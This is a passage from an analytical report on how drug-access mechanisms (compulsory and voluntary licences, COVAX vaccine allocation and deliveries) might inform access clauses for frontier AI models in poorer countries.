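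| 4 September 2007 | Apotex, still without voluntary licences, applies for a compulsory one |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada's patent commissioner grants it for up to two years |
| 4 October 2007 | Canada notifies the WTO |
| October 2007 to May 2008 | Rwanda holds a public tender, which Apotex wins at $0.195 a tablet |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships 7,628,000 tablets, completing the order |

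The two shipments totalled 14.4 million tablets, enough to treat about 19,700 people for a year at two tablets a day. At the tender price, they cost roughly $2.8 million.

Canada concluded that its system worked, because its own procedure took just over two months of the three and a half years. Elliott concluded the opposite. MSF had asked Apotex to develop the tablet and planned to order it, but gave up because no eligible country would notify the WTO. Each licence covered one quantity for one country, so a second customer would have had to start the process again. Apotex said in 2008 that it would not repeat the process without major changes to the law. A year later, in *Second shipment of life saving AIDS drug leaving for Africa*, it said the "costly and complicated process" had deterred other companies.

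Both accounts can be right. Canada issued the licence quickly, but the rules gave manufacturers little reason to prepare a product for a market that might never appear. *A one-time-only combination* (2013) argues that having to announce an order in advance also leaves a developing country open to pressure from drug companies. Canada added some of the other obstacles, such as a list of eligible drugs and the two-year limit, without the WTO requiring them.

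Demand was also weaker than the size of the HIV epidemic would suggest. In a 2007 article for Intellectual Property Watch, Cronin reported MSF's observation that Rwanda already imported generic versions of the medicine. By Elliott's figures, Apotex's price was $146 per patient per year, compared with $176 for the cheapest generic with a published price. The $30 saving was useful but hardly justified a four-year legal effort.

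Bolivia notified the WTO in 2021 that it wanted COVID-19 vaccine from a Canadian manufacturer, Biolyse, but Canada never granted the licence. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes the Article 31bis system as "practically unused" and notes that 25 WTO members had still not accepted the amendment. Elliott proposed a single licence that would let a manufacturer supply any eligible country in any quantity and pay royalties as it sold. An AI access clause that required a new approval for each country and each model would probably go largely unused too.

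### Licences as bargaining power

Compulsory licences have worked better where the government that wanted the medicine had a local producer. In India, Bayer charged Rs 280,428 (about $5,600) a month for sorafenib, a drug for advanced kidney and liver cancer. The Indian company Natco asked Bayer for a voluntary licence in December 2010, and Bayer refused within three weeks. Indian law allows an application for a compulsory licence only three years after the patent's grant, so Natco applied in July 2011. The patent controller granted the licence in March 2012, requiring Natco to sell the drug at Rs 8,800 a month, about 97 per cent below Bayer's price. The Bombay High Court upheld the licence in *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India Through The Secretary* (Sanklecha, 2014), which sets out this sequence of events.

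India's patent controller found that Bayer had reached only slightly more than 2 per cent of eligible patients, according to White & Case's *Indian Patent Office Grants Compulsory License*, and that its price was not reasonably affordable. Natco also had to make the drug in India and give it free to at least 600 patients a year, BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar* reports. These terms came from Indian law and the controller's order. TRIPS neither required nor prevented the price ceiling. An access clause for frontier AI could likewise leave prices to the authority that issues the licence.

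The controller set Bayer's royalty at 6 per cent of Natco's sales, and an appeal tribunal raised it to 7 per cent. That is about Rs 616 per patient per month, or 0.2 per cent of what Bayer had been charging. Bayer complained that the royalty ignored its research spending. This objection would carry more weight if rich countries also set royalties that way. Bayer reached so few patients in India that the licence probably cost it little revenue there.

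Brazil threatened for years to issue compulsory licences before it issued one. In 2007 Merck offered to cut the price of its HIV drug efavirenz from $1.59 to $1.10 a pill. The government thought this too little, licensed the patent in May, and bought Indian generics for about $0.45 a pill. Thailand's licence for lopinavir/ritonavir preceded Abbott's 2007 price cut, but it also led Abbott to withdraw its applications to register new medicines in Thailand. Elliott lists such refusals to register medicines, along with threats of trade sanctions, among the pressures that deter governments from using their rights.

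Legal threats can have a similar effect. WTO law allows a "non-violation complaint", in which one government claims that another has deprived it of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. Article 31bis rules out such complaints against the export route. Ordinary compulsory licences have relied for protection on a moratorium that members must keep renewing. South Centre found in February 2026 that only the United States and Switzerland had reservations about it. Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of WTO patent rules, warns that without the moratorium any country that issued a licence would invite a challenge.

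### The 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending several parts of TRIPS, including its protection of trade secrets, for the length of the pandemic. The United States first opposed the idea and then changed its position, as *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022) recounts. WTO members' decision in June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, it lets eligible developing countries license patents on COVID-19 vaccines and export any share of what they make. It does not cover treatments or tests, and it gives no access to a manufacturer's secret know-how.

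By then the worst of the vaccine shortage was over. Governments that use the decision must notify the WTO, and South Centre's *TRIPS Matrix* (2024) lists no such notification.

Patents were not the only barrier. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, which had much the same effect as a free licence. But it did not teach other firms how to make the vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company that WHO had chosen to develop a similar vaccine, had to work out much of the process for itself and had only a laboratory-scale version by early 2022. This case is a closer precedent for frontier AI than the licensing of any pill.

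### Voluntary licences

A voluntary licence can include the know-how, because the owner is cooperating. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates with patent owners, licenses their products to several generic firms and publishes the contracts. The patent owner still decides which countries to include. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its COVID-19 pill, for example, covered 95 countries with about half the world's population.

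Gilead bypassed the pool for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, it licensed six generic manufacturers directly (Gilead, 2024). The licences are royalty-free and cover 120 countries, most of them low- or lower-middle-income. Gilead also promised to supply its own product at no profit until the generic firms could meet demand, and its *Len Global Access Fact Sheet* describes early technology transfers to the licensees.

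The United States approved the first generic version of the HIV prevention drug lenacapavir, made by Dr. Reddy's Laboratories, only 16 months after it approved Gilead's own product (Cullinan, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*, 2026). The generic is expected to cost $40 a year, compared with Gilead's American list price of $28,218 at launch. The first delivery of the generic went to Zambia in November 2026, with deliveries to Uganda expected within days and to Zimbabwe in early 2027 (Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

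The licence was only one reason generic lenacapavir arrived quickly. Dr. Reddy's also received money, technical help and support with regulators from Unitaid and two partner organisations. In the meantime, demand was "far outstripping" Gilead's supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026). The owner of long-acting cabotegravir, another injection against HIV, licensed it through the Medicines Patent Pool in 2022, but affordable generics have taken years to reach many countries.

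Supply could still fail for lack of a small component. People starting lenacapavir take four tablets over two days alongside their first injections. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensee did not intend to make the tablets and that another was months from applying for approval, since patients need them only once and the market is small. Gilead held that supplying generic versions was now up to the licensees. No one had publicly committed to supplying enough tablets for the first generic injections. Make Medicines Affordable campaigns for wider licensing, but the gap it describes is specific and easy to check.

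Gilead also chose which countries to leave out of the licences, and it excluded most of Latin America, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. These are the same middle-income countries that fared badly under tiered pricing. In September 2026 Gilead agreed to sell to the region through the Pan American Health Organization, but Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no price, volume or delivery date. The licences also allow generic lenacapavir as a treatment only for people who have already tried many other HIV drugs. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, has asked Gilead to remove this limit.

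### What a licence could compel an AI developer to do

A compulsory licence lets a competitor use a patent without the owner's consent, but it does not make the owner hand anything over. That is enough for most pills, because the patent describes the compound and a chemist can analyse a tablet from any pharmacy. It would achieve very little for a frontier model, because developers of closed models keep the weights, the training data and much of the method secret. A government could license all of a developer's patents and still not have the model. Article 39 of TRIPS protects valuable secrets for as long as the owner can keep them. It imposes no duty to publish them, and TRIPS has no equivalent for secrets of Article 31, which allows compulsory licensing of patents.

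An AI clause would therefore have to compel the developer to act. It could require the developer to deliver the weights to an approved operator in the recipient country, or to keep the weights and serve that country's users on set terms. The second duty is closer to the obligations governments place on electricity and telephone companies than to a patent licence, and it leaves the recipient at risk of being cut off.

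Either duty needs the cooperation of the host state. India could license sorafenib because the patent, the factory and the licensee were all under Indian law. Kenya has no such authority over model weights stored in Virginia. Only the host state can readily order the developer to act, so the countries seeking access would depend on the government that can also block it. The security exception in Article 73 of TRIPS lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied that wording, the host state could probably refuse to transfer any model it regarded as sensitive.

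Recipient governments might have one threat to use against developers. They could refuse to enforce, within their borders, the usual contract term that forbids customers to train competing models on a model's answers. This would be the nearest equivalent to Brazil's threat to license a local factory, but it is weaker, because the developer can close suspected accounts, and anyone copying the model still needs chips, engineers and a large volume of answers.

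Even with the weights, the recipient would need chips and skilled staff to run the service. A patent licence would do little to help it get the chips. Article 31(c) of the TRIPS Agreement allows compulsory licences on semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct, and a country that obtained one would still have no factory able to make advanced chips.

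Licensing is also slow. About 26 months passed between Rwanda's notification and the last Apotex shipment, and almost the same time between Gilead's licences and the first generic lenacapavir in Zambia. Both medicines worked as well after the wait as before it, but a frontier model would be several generations old by then. Under India's rule, Natco had to wait three years before it could even apply for a licence. To be useful, an AI licence would have to cover future models automatically, starting when the developer releases each one.

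### The risk of handing over weights

When generic drugs are poorly made or diverted, regulators can recall a batch or close a factory, but they cannot recall copied model weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to answer requests it was built to refuse, and run it where the developer cannot see what users ask. Sharing the weights with six licensees, the number Gilead chose, would add at least six sites to defend against theft.

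Giving a foreign health ministry a model's weights adds little risk if the model is no more capable than the open-weight models anyone can already download, but it also adds little benefit. Both the risk and the benefit grow as the model gets closer to the frontier. A treaty could therefore provide for transferring the weights of older models after safety tests and offer only hosted access to the newest.

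Recipients could fairly object that this delay would keep them permanently behind. It may matter little for a service that answers patients' questions or helps teachers plan lessons, but it matters more for defending a bank or a power grid, where attackers may already have better AI. These defenders would need dependable hosted access, which a licence cannot provide without the host state's consent.

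### Open-weight models as generic competition

Open-weight models already have some of the same effects as generic medicines. Once a developer publishes weights under a permissive licence, any company with suitable chips can sell access to the same model. These companies compete on price, so none can charge much more than the cost of running the model without offering better service.

An openly licensed model can be much cheaper to use than a closed one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model under a licence that allows commercial use. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a closed model that R1 roughly matched on mathematics and programming tests. This 27-fold difference is comparable to the gap between Bayer's and Natco's prices for sorafenib. Prices per token are an imperfect guide,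 though, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task and a company can sell below cost to win customers.

Unlike a generic pill, which contains the same drug as the original, an open-weight model usually competes with what the leading developers sold some months earlier. Finke estimates a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, which gives a rough idea of the lag because many of the Chinese models are open-weight. Competition from open-weight models should therefore hold down the price of last year's abilities, but it puts much less pressure on the price of a model with no open equivalent.

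African users appear to be choosing the cheaper option. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Much of that is probably use of the company's free chatbot, which is hosted in a different state and offers no protection against a cut-off. Running downloaded weights gives users more independence. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, adapted Meta's Llama model to answer questions in Swahili from pregnant women and new mothers, and Meta cannot take back Jacaranda's copy.

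The supply of new open models is less secure. Publishing a model, like Gilead's licensing, is a company's choice, and a developer can keep its next model closed if that looks more profitable or if its government objects. Computing power is the other weak point, like the missing lenacapavir tablets. A treaty could address both problems without forcing companies to reveal secrets. Its members could pay developers to publish models that pass safety tests, much as donors paid vaccine makers to commit capacity. They could also pool computing power by region to run the models, as Stauffacher proposes.

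## COVAX: pooled purchase and its allocation record

A licence adds supply only once another factory is running. In the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries also needed doses from existing factories, and richer governments were ahead of them in the queue. COVAX tried to buy vaccines jointly for nearly every country and divide them by a published rule. Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, launched it in April 2020, and UNICEF handled much of the buying and shipping. Nobody had tried such a global scheme before, so its record is the best available evidence of how well a promise of access is kept in a severe shortage.

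### How countries bought through COVAX

COVAX had 193 participating countries and territories, according to *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), the first of two independent evaluations that Gavi commissioned. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* explains that donors paid for the vaccines of 92 participants with incomes below about $4,000 per person. The other participants paid for themselves. Under the terms MSF (2022) describes, a self-financing country committed to buy doses through Gavi, made a down payment and promised to pay the rest later.

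Some self-financing countries chose an arrangement that let them turn down particular vaccines. *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), a guide for governments, gives the formula for what they could buy:

share of each vaccine = doses the country wanted / doses COVAX planned to buy for everyone

A country that wanted 10 million doses out of a planned 1 billion could buy 1 per cent of COVAX's supply of each vaccine.

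For a self-financing country, joining was a form of insurance. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, and a government that had signed with one company might end up with nothing. COVAX spread the risk over many candidates, and buying for so many people at once was also meant to lower prices. But a rich government could get the same insurance by signing contracts with several companies itself. Cooper and colleagues found that COVAX's designers expected some of this direct buying but did not foresee its scale or its effect on everyone else's supply.

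Gavi signed advance purchase contracts with manufacturers, often before regulators had approved the vaccines. A contract could combine a firm order, which Gavi had to pay for, with an option to buy more later. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) reports that options made up more than half of the supply that Gavi secured. Options suited Gavi because it was still waiting for donors' money and did not know how many doses countries would want. They were probably less attractive to manufacturers, who had other customers ready to commit.

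Donors and drug companies from rich countries shaped the first design of COVAX, and the countries that would depend on it had little say. Gavi staff chose to work this way because they wanted to move quickly. Cooper and colleagues think this choice helps explain why some governments felt little ownership of the scheme and criticised it sharply when deliveries fell behind.

### The allocation rule

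WHO (2020) published the rule for dividing the doses in September 2020, before any vaccine was ready. In the first phase, every participant would receive doses for 20 per cent of its population, or fewer if it had asked for fewer. The first instalment would cover 3 per cent of the population, enough for health and social care workers in most countries, and later ones would cover people over 65 and those with conditions that made COVID-19 more dangerous. Coverage was to rise at a similar pace in all countries, so that none reached 20 per cent long before the others. WHO allowed exceptions for countries that were not ready to use their doses and for very small states, where several tiny shipments would be wasteful.

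The second phase would begin once every participating country had received enough vaccine for 20 per cent of its population. If vaccine was still very scarce, countries at higher risk would receive theirs faster. WHO proposed to judge risk by how quickly the virus was spreading and how strong each health system was, including how full its hospitals were. According to the guide for governments, a low-risk country would wait weeks longer, rather than months, and would still get everything it had ordered.

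A taskforce of WHO and Gavi staff ran the allocation model and drafted a proposal for each round. The Independent Allocation of Vaccines Group, 12 experts serving in a personal capacity, checked and approved it. Gavi carried out the decision with UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization. WHO wanted independent approval to protect the decisions from undue influence. This concern was reasonable because the same organisations were also asking governments for money and negotiating with drug companies.

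The experts who approved allocations could not make manufacturers deliver the doses. In the first two rounds, COVAX allocated 237 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and 1.2 million of Pfizer's. Countries expected these doses by May 2021, and health ministries planned campaigns around them, but *More Pain, More Gain!* finds that little more than 32 million arrived.

WHO gave several reasons for dividing doses by population. The virus was everywhere, and nobody could predict where it would be worst when the vaccines arrived. A guaranteed share would also encourage governments to join, and manufacturers could see in advance roughly where their products would go. WHO considered using death rates to measure need in the second phase, but left them out because many countries' figures were incomplete or not comparable.

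### Equal shares for unequal countries

Allocating doses by population had a serious flaw, because it ignored how many people each country had already vaccinated. For example, two countries each have 10 million people. One has vaccinated 60 per cent through its own contracts, and the other 2 per cent. If COVAX divides 4 million doses between them by population, each gets 2 million. At two doses per person, that covers 1 million people in each country, so coverage rises to 70 per cent in the first and 12 per cent in the second. Giving all 4 million doses to the second country would have raised its coverage to 22 per cent. Many of its nurses and older people would still have been unprotected, whereas the first country had probably vaccinated most of its own.

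The rule produced this result because it counted only the doses that came through COVAX. Cooper and colleagues confirm that allocations ignored doses from other sources until September 2021. In defence of the rule, a self-financing country had paid for its share and might not have joined if negotiating its own supply successfully meant losing that share. A scheme that sells insurance to rich countries while trying to serve the neediest first will eventually face this conflict. Cooper and colleagues conclude that including richer countries as paying customers in some ways undermined the aim of equity.

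An AI access clause could repeat the mistake if it divided computing capacity by population alone. A country whose banks and hospitals already had contracts with the developer would then receive as much per person as a country with none.

Equal shares were even harder to justify because the epidemic was worse in some countries than in others. Ghana received one of COVAX's first shipments in February 2021, when it had recorded 86,000 cases. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* contrasts Ghana with Peru, which had a similar population and 1.4 million recorded cases. Differences in testing may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

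Emanuel, Persad, Kern and 16 co-authors proposed the best-known alternative, the Fair Priority Model, in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (2020). They argued that a fair division should depend on how much harm each dose would prevent. In the first phase, vaccine would go where it would prevent the most premature death, measured in years of life lost. The second phase would also consider economic and social damage, such as people falling into poverty, and the third would favour countries where the virus was spreading fastest. Penn Today's *Who should get COVID-19 vaccine first* compares this plan with WHO's population rule and with a proposal to start with health workers and the elderly everywhere.

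In the example of the two countries, the Fair Priority Model would usually favour the one with 2 per cent coverage, since a dose there is more likely to reach someone at high risk. It might favour the other country if the virus was barely circulating in the first. That choice could save more lives that month, but it would be hard to explain to a government with almost no vaccine, and the virus might spread in that country before the next shipment arrived.

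The model also gives extra weight to deaths early in life, which *Combatting Covid-19* calls unethically selective. The same article argues that Emanuel and colleagues offer very little on how to divide vaccine between countries. That criticism is hard to accept, because the three phases are a way of ranking countries.

In practice, the countries most in need often have the worst data. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) later estimated that vaccines had prevented about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, but about 180,000 based on excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. An allocation rule based on official figures could have badly understated the need in the poorest countries, and one based on excess deaths would have relied on estimates for many of them.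 Vaccination coverage is a cruder guide to need, but governments were already counting the doses they gave.

### The change of rule in September 2021

COVAX eventually used coverage to allocate doses. Gavi's *Annex B* (2021), a paper for its board, proposed that allocations from the last quarter of 2021 take account of each country's total coverage and of how many doses it could use before they expired. Gavi explained that its partners had written the original rule before any country had begun vaccinating, when nobody knew which governments would secure their own deals.

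The independent experts met on 17 September and supported reserving all of October's supply for countries where coverage was low, counting vaccines from every source. They reasoned that these countries were probably relying on COVAX alone (WHO, *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access*, 2021). Guarascio (2021) reported for Reuters that the round included about 75 million doses for 49 countries. At the time, about half of the more than 90 poorer countries that COVAX served had vaccinated less than 20 per cent of their people. A Ugandan immunisation official welcomed the new method but told Guarascio that COVAX should have used it from the start.

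The change seems late, because the original uncertainty about who would get vaccine had largely gone by July 2021, when every high-income country had given as many doses as it had people. Even after October, the method could still change. WHO's slides showed that later rounds that year would probably use other criteria, and Cooper and colleagues found that COVAX ran every round in 2021 differently. They judged the process pragmatic, but too complicated for countries to follow.

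The old rule probably did less damage than the example suggests, because most of COVAX's doses were already going to poorer countries. By September 2021, self-financing countries had received 58 million of 261 million doses, according to Gavi's *COVAX key strategic issues* (2021). The misdirected share is hard to calculate, because some self-financing countries had few other vaccines and some of the 92 donor-funded countries had deals of their own. But sending all 58 million doses to the least vaccinated countries would still have left them far behind, because COVAX had too little vaccine in the first nine months of 2021 for any rule to close the gap.

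The planned second phase, with its scores for threat and vulnerability, never operated as WHO had designed it. A new phase began in February 2022, when vaccine was becoming plentiful, and COVAX started asking countries what they wanted. From August 2022 countries could order from Gavi at any time, and the allocation rounds ended.

### Deliveries against the target

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By September, Gavi had cut its forecast to 1.4 billion, as Joi (2021) reported in *COVAX*. Deliveries fell short of that too, and COVAX did not supply its billionth dose until 15 January 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of the first vaccination campaigns.

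The table shows cumulative deliveries. The November 2021 figures come from Gavi's *COVAX key strategic issues*, a later board paper with the same title as September's. The October 2023 figures come from Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023), and those for the end of 2021 and for the closure come from the two evaluations.

| Date | Doses to all countries | Doses to donor-funded countries |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 261 million | 204 million |
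| 17 November 2021 | about 508 million | about 408 million |
| End of 2021 | almost 1 billion | 833 million |
| October 2023 | 1.97 billion | 1.76 billion |
| Closure, end of 2023 | 1.98 billion | almost 1.8 billion |

COVAX missed its main target by half, but roughly four-fifths of the missing doses had been meant for countries that paid for their own. Planners had set aside 950 million doses for these self-financing countries and another 950 million for the poorest countries, whose doses were funded by donors. The donor-funded countries received 833 million, or 88 per cent of their target. The self-financing countries received only about 125 million, and many of the richer ones had bought vaccine elsewhere.

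For the donor-funded countries, the larger failure was late delivery. They had received about 408 million doses by mid-November 2021, so roughly half of their total for the year arrived in the last six weeks. Doses that arrived in December could not be used against the waves of infection earlier in the year, but they counted just as much toward an annual target as doses that arrived before those waves.

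Vaccination coverage followed national income closely. The table shows the share of people fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 (Watson and colleagues, excluding China), COVAX's share of all doses delivered in 2021 (Cooper and colleagues), and coverage of older adults by the end of 2023 (RTI International).

| Income group | Fully vaccinated, December 2021 | COVAX's share of doses, 2021 | Older adults fully vaccinated, 2023 |
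|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 1.3% | 95% |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 37% in donor-funded countries, 2% in others | over 75% |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 38%, excluding India | over 75% |
| Low | 3.6% | 79% | 39% |

Low-income countries depended on COVAX far more than other countries, and they were also the least vaccinated. This does not show that COVAX served them worse than other suppliers would have, since those suppliers supplied them with few doses. Over the life of the scheme, COVAX delivered 0.45 doses per person in low-income countries, compared with 0.15 from all other sources together. But depending on a single channel left these countries without an alternative when it failed.

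### The case for COVAX

COVAX's defenders point out that no earlier vaccine had reached poor countries so quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020. COVAX delivered doses to India in January 2021 and to other donor-funded countries in February. Cooper and colleagues call this a historically short delay, because low-income countries typically wait years for a new vaccine. COVAX also obtained the lowest prices on the market for low- and lower-middle-income countries and raised more than $12 billion to pay for their doses.

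The comparison with earlier vaccines is accurate but sets a low standard. A child who receives a pneumonia vaccine several years after its launch still gets most of the benefit, because the disease is just as common as before. In a pandemic, much of the benefit comes in the first year. COVAX also shortened the wait for a first delivery far more than the wait for a useful quantity. The first shipments were very small, and after a full year of vaccination fewer than 4 in 100 people in low-income countries had completed a course.

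### Lives saved and lives lost

Watson and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how many deaths vaccination prevented in 185 countries and territories between December 2020 and December 2021. The model divides each country's population by age and tracks people as they become infected, recover and gradually lose immunity. The researchers adjusted the rate of spread until the model reproduced actual deaths, then ran it again without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Using excess deaths as the measure, they estimated that vaccines from all sources prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide, including 7.4 million in the donor-funded countries.

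To estimate how many deaths meeting the targets would have prevented, the researchers modelled each country's vaccination programme scaled up to reach the target by December 2021. If every low-income country had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of its people, vaccines would have prevented 45 per cent more deaths there, or about 80,000 more. Reaching WHO's later target of 40 per cent would have prevented 111 per cent more, or about 200,000. Across all 92 donor-funded countries, the researchers estimated that meeting the 20 per cent target would have prevented 156,900 deaths.

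These figures measure the harm of having too few doses better than the harm of getting them late. The researchers multiplied each country's actual programme by a constant, so a country that gave most of its doses in November still does so in the model, but gives more of them. Delivering the doses sooner as well would probably have saved more lives. The model also assumes that governments and the public would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which is unlikely. People would have stayed at home more, so the estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented may be too high.

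Gavi commissioned a separate analysis from Imperial College London, where Watson and colleagues also worked, to estimate how many deaths COVAX itself had prevented. According to RTI International, the analysis found that COVAX doses prevented an estimated 857,000 deaths in donor-funded countries by the end of 2021 and 2.7 million by the end of 2022. That was about a fifth of the 13.3 million deaths prevented there by vaccines from all sources. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths* reports that the share was about three-quarters in low-income countries, which had little other vaccine.

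The 2.7 million figure is best understood as the number of lives saved by doses that passed through COVAX. It is not the number of people who would have died if COVAX had never existed, because nearly half of its doses were donations, and some donors would have sent them directly.

RTI International also cites a study by Moore and colleagues, who modelled fair sharing of vaccines between countries and estimated that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million more deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. That is several times the number of deaths attributed to COVAX missing its 20 per cent target, because full sharing would have gone well beyond what COVAX promised. The estimate reflects unequal distribution across the whole world, and COVAX controlled only a small part of that distribution.

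### Why the doses came late

Rich countries' own purchases did the most to keep vaccine from COVAX. By December 2021 people worldwide had received about 8 billion doses, and the independent experts had approved the allocation of 730 million, less than a tenth of that number. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* (2021), a statement by the same experts, accuses rich countries of hoarding and manufacturers of failing to deliver the doses they were contracted to supply to COVAX. Oxfam's *A dose of reality* found that Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had sold COVAX 1 per cent of their contracted supply, Moderna 3 per cent, AstraZeneca 19 per cent and Johnson & Johnson 25 per cent. Oxfam was campaigning against these manufacturers, but it used the companies' own figures along with data from Airfinity, an analytics firm.

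COVAX had little means of enforcing its place in the queue for vaccines. Gavi mostly avoided criticising governments in public, partly because many were also its donors. The experts asked countries with high coverage to swap delivery dates with COVAX, which would have moved doses to poorer countries sooner without extra production. A binding duty to swap would have been more useful than a request, and a treaty could include such a duty.

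Late money was also a problem, though it is harder to say how much it mattered. Donors needed time to approve their contributions, so Gavi could not sign large orders in the middle of 2020, when rich governments were signing theirs. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of ways to finance pandemic responses, lists the lack of cash reserves as one cause of delay. Cooper and colleagues, however, could not establish that the shortage of cash did much to delay the contracts, or that earlier contracts would have brought earlier deliveries. Manufacturers might still have served their home governments first. COVAX had almost $2.5 billion in donor funds left over when it closed, so the total raised was not the constraint.

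COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, for the vaccine it supplied to donor-funded countries, and lost that supply when India suspended exports in 2021. Money from Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped expand the Serum Institute's factories. That investment increased the world's supply, but it did not protect COVAX from the Indian government's decision.

COVAX could have tried to increase supply by bringing in more manufacturers. Cooper and colleagues found that it made little effort to spread vaccine technology, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations had limited funds for doing so on a large scale. COVAX also took no firm position on the proposal by India and South Africa to suspend patent rules, saying that such questions were outside its remit. Critics quoted in *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency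 in COVAX* saw this as self-defeating. The Moderna case suggests that a patent waiver alone would not have helped much in 2021, but an early programme to share know-how might have.

### Donated doses

COVAX's original design did not provide for donations. COVAX agreed principles for them with donors in December 2020 and received the first in May 2021, according to Gavi's *COVAX resource mobilisation update* (2021). By September, 16 donors had promised 660 million doses and delivered about 110 million. *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters* reports that the United States had promised to donate at least 1.1 billion doses before 2023 and had shipped 200 million by late October 2021. Donations still made up more than half of COVAX's shipments in 2021, and 47 per cent (926 million doses) over the life of the scheme.

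Without donations, COVAX would have delivered far less in 2021. But donated doses were a poor substitute for doses COVAX had bought, because the donor decided when they came and often where they went. Many donors earmarked doses for particular countries, which bypassed the allocation rule. Others announced gifts at short notice, when the vaccine was close to expiring, and the experts had to hold extra rounds to place them. A poor country might then have only a few weeks to collect the doses, move them to clinics and persuade people to come. The experts wrote that this way of working "is not acceptable and needs to end".

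Donors of AI access could behave similarly. A company or government could offer spare computing capacity, choose the recipients and withdraw the offer when demand at home rose. COVAX's experience suggests setting minimum terms for gifts in advance, such as a notice period, a minimum duration and a ban on earmarking.

### The humanitarian reserve

COVAX set aside up to 5 per cent of its doses for people national programmes might miss, such as refugees, asylum seekers and people displaced by war. The guide for governments put this at 100 million doses by the end of 2021, though RTI International gives the target as 50 million. Aid agencies could apply from May 2021, and a committee of humanitarian organisations decided who would receive doses. By the end of August it had received four applications and approved one.

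Liability terms were the main obstacle specific to the reserve. Manufacturers would supply a new vaccine only if someone else agreed to pay compensation claims for any harm it caused. Governments could agree to this, and COVAX set up a compensation scheme to help poorer governments. Aid agencies working in conflict zones usually had no government partner to take on the liability. Gavi asked every manufacturer to waive the condition for the reserve, but by September 2021 only three had agreed. Most of COVAX's vaccines therefore remained unavailable to agencies working alone, including in places that only they could reach. General shortages also limited what the reserve could offer.

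The reserve delivered nearly 2.5 million doses, for refugees and displaced people in Iran and Uganda. That is 5 per cent of the lower target and 2.5 per cent of the higher one. The money was available, since Gavi's board had set aside 5 per cent of its donor funds for the reserve in March 2021. But COVAX lacked a liability agreement with manufacturers and was trying to negotiate one during the emergency, when they had plenty of other buyers.

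### From shortage to surplus

Countries also needed refrigerators, syringes, vehicles and staff to use the vaccine. COVAX's partners at first expected other organisations, notably the World Bank, to pay for most of this. Gavi provided $150 million early on for cold storage and technical help. It approved another $775 million in June 2021, once it was clear that the other funding was slow. Only a small part of the $775 million had reached countries by the end of the year. RTI International notes that delivery money was not available when the first vaccines arrived.

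Weak delivery capacity cannot explain the shortage in early 2021, when most countries had few doses to deliver. It mattered much more from the end of that year, as shipments rose and public demand fell. In January 2022, COVAX's partners began giving intensive help to 34 countries with coverage below 10 per cent. In the donor-funded countries of this group, the share of people who had completed a first course rose from 3 to 28 per cent by May 2023. That is a large gain, but supply was also improving, and the evaluation had no comparison group. By the end of 2023, supply was ample, but only about 36 per cent of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. Many people no longer saw the disease as a threat, and misinformation had put others off.

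COVAX now had too much vaccine. It kept accepting donations through 2022 and 2023, partly to keep donors happy and partly to stop their spare doses going to waste. To make room, it did not use its options to buy more, and it got manufacturers to reduce its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. About 9 per cent of its vaccine still went unused before reaching any country.

RTI International judges that COVAX managed the surplus well, and the options did save it from buying doses that nobody wanted. However, that judgement relies on insiders, since 30 of the 31 people RTI interviewed for its review of COVAX's purchasing and allocation came from the four organisations that ran the scheme. Several interviewees worried that manufacturers, having seen COVAX cut back orders it had promised to pay for, might be slower to trust the next joint buyer that asked for a place in the queue.

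## Reserved shares of production for WHO

COVAX had signed contracts for vaccine but could not make manufacturers deliver while other buyers were waiting. A real-time share is meant to solve this problem. Each manufacturer promises WHO a fixed percentage of its output and delivers it as the doses are produced, rather than after filling other orders. Ideally, companies make the promise before an emergency, when nobody is bidding against WHO for the same doses.

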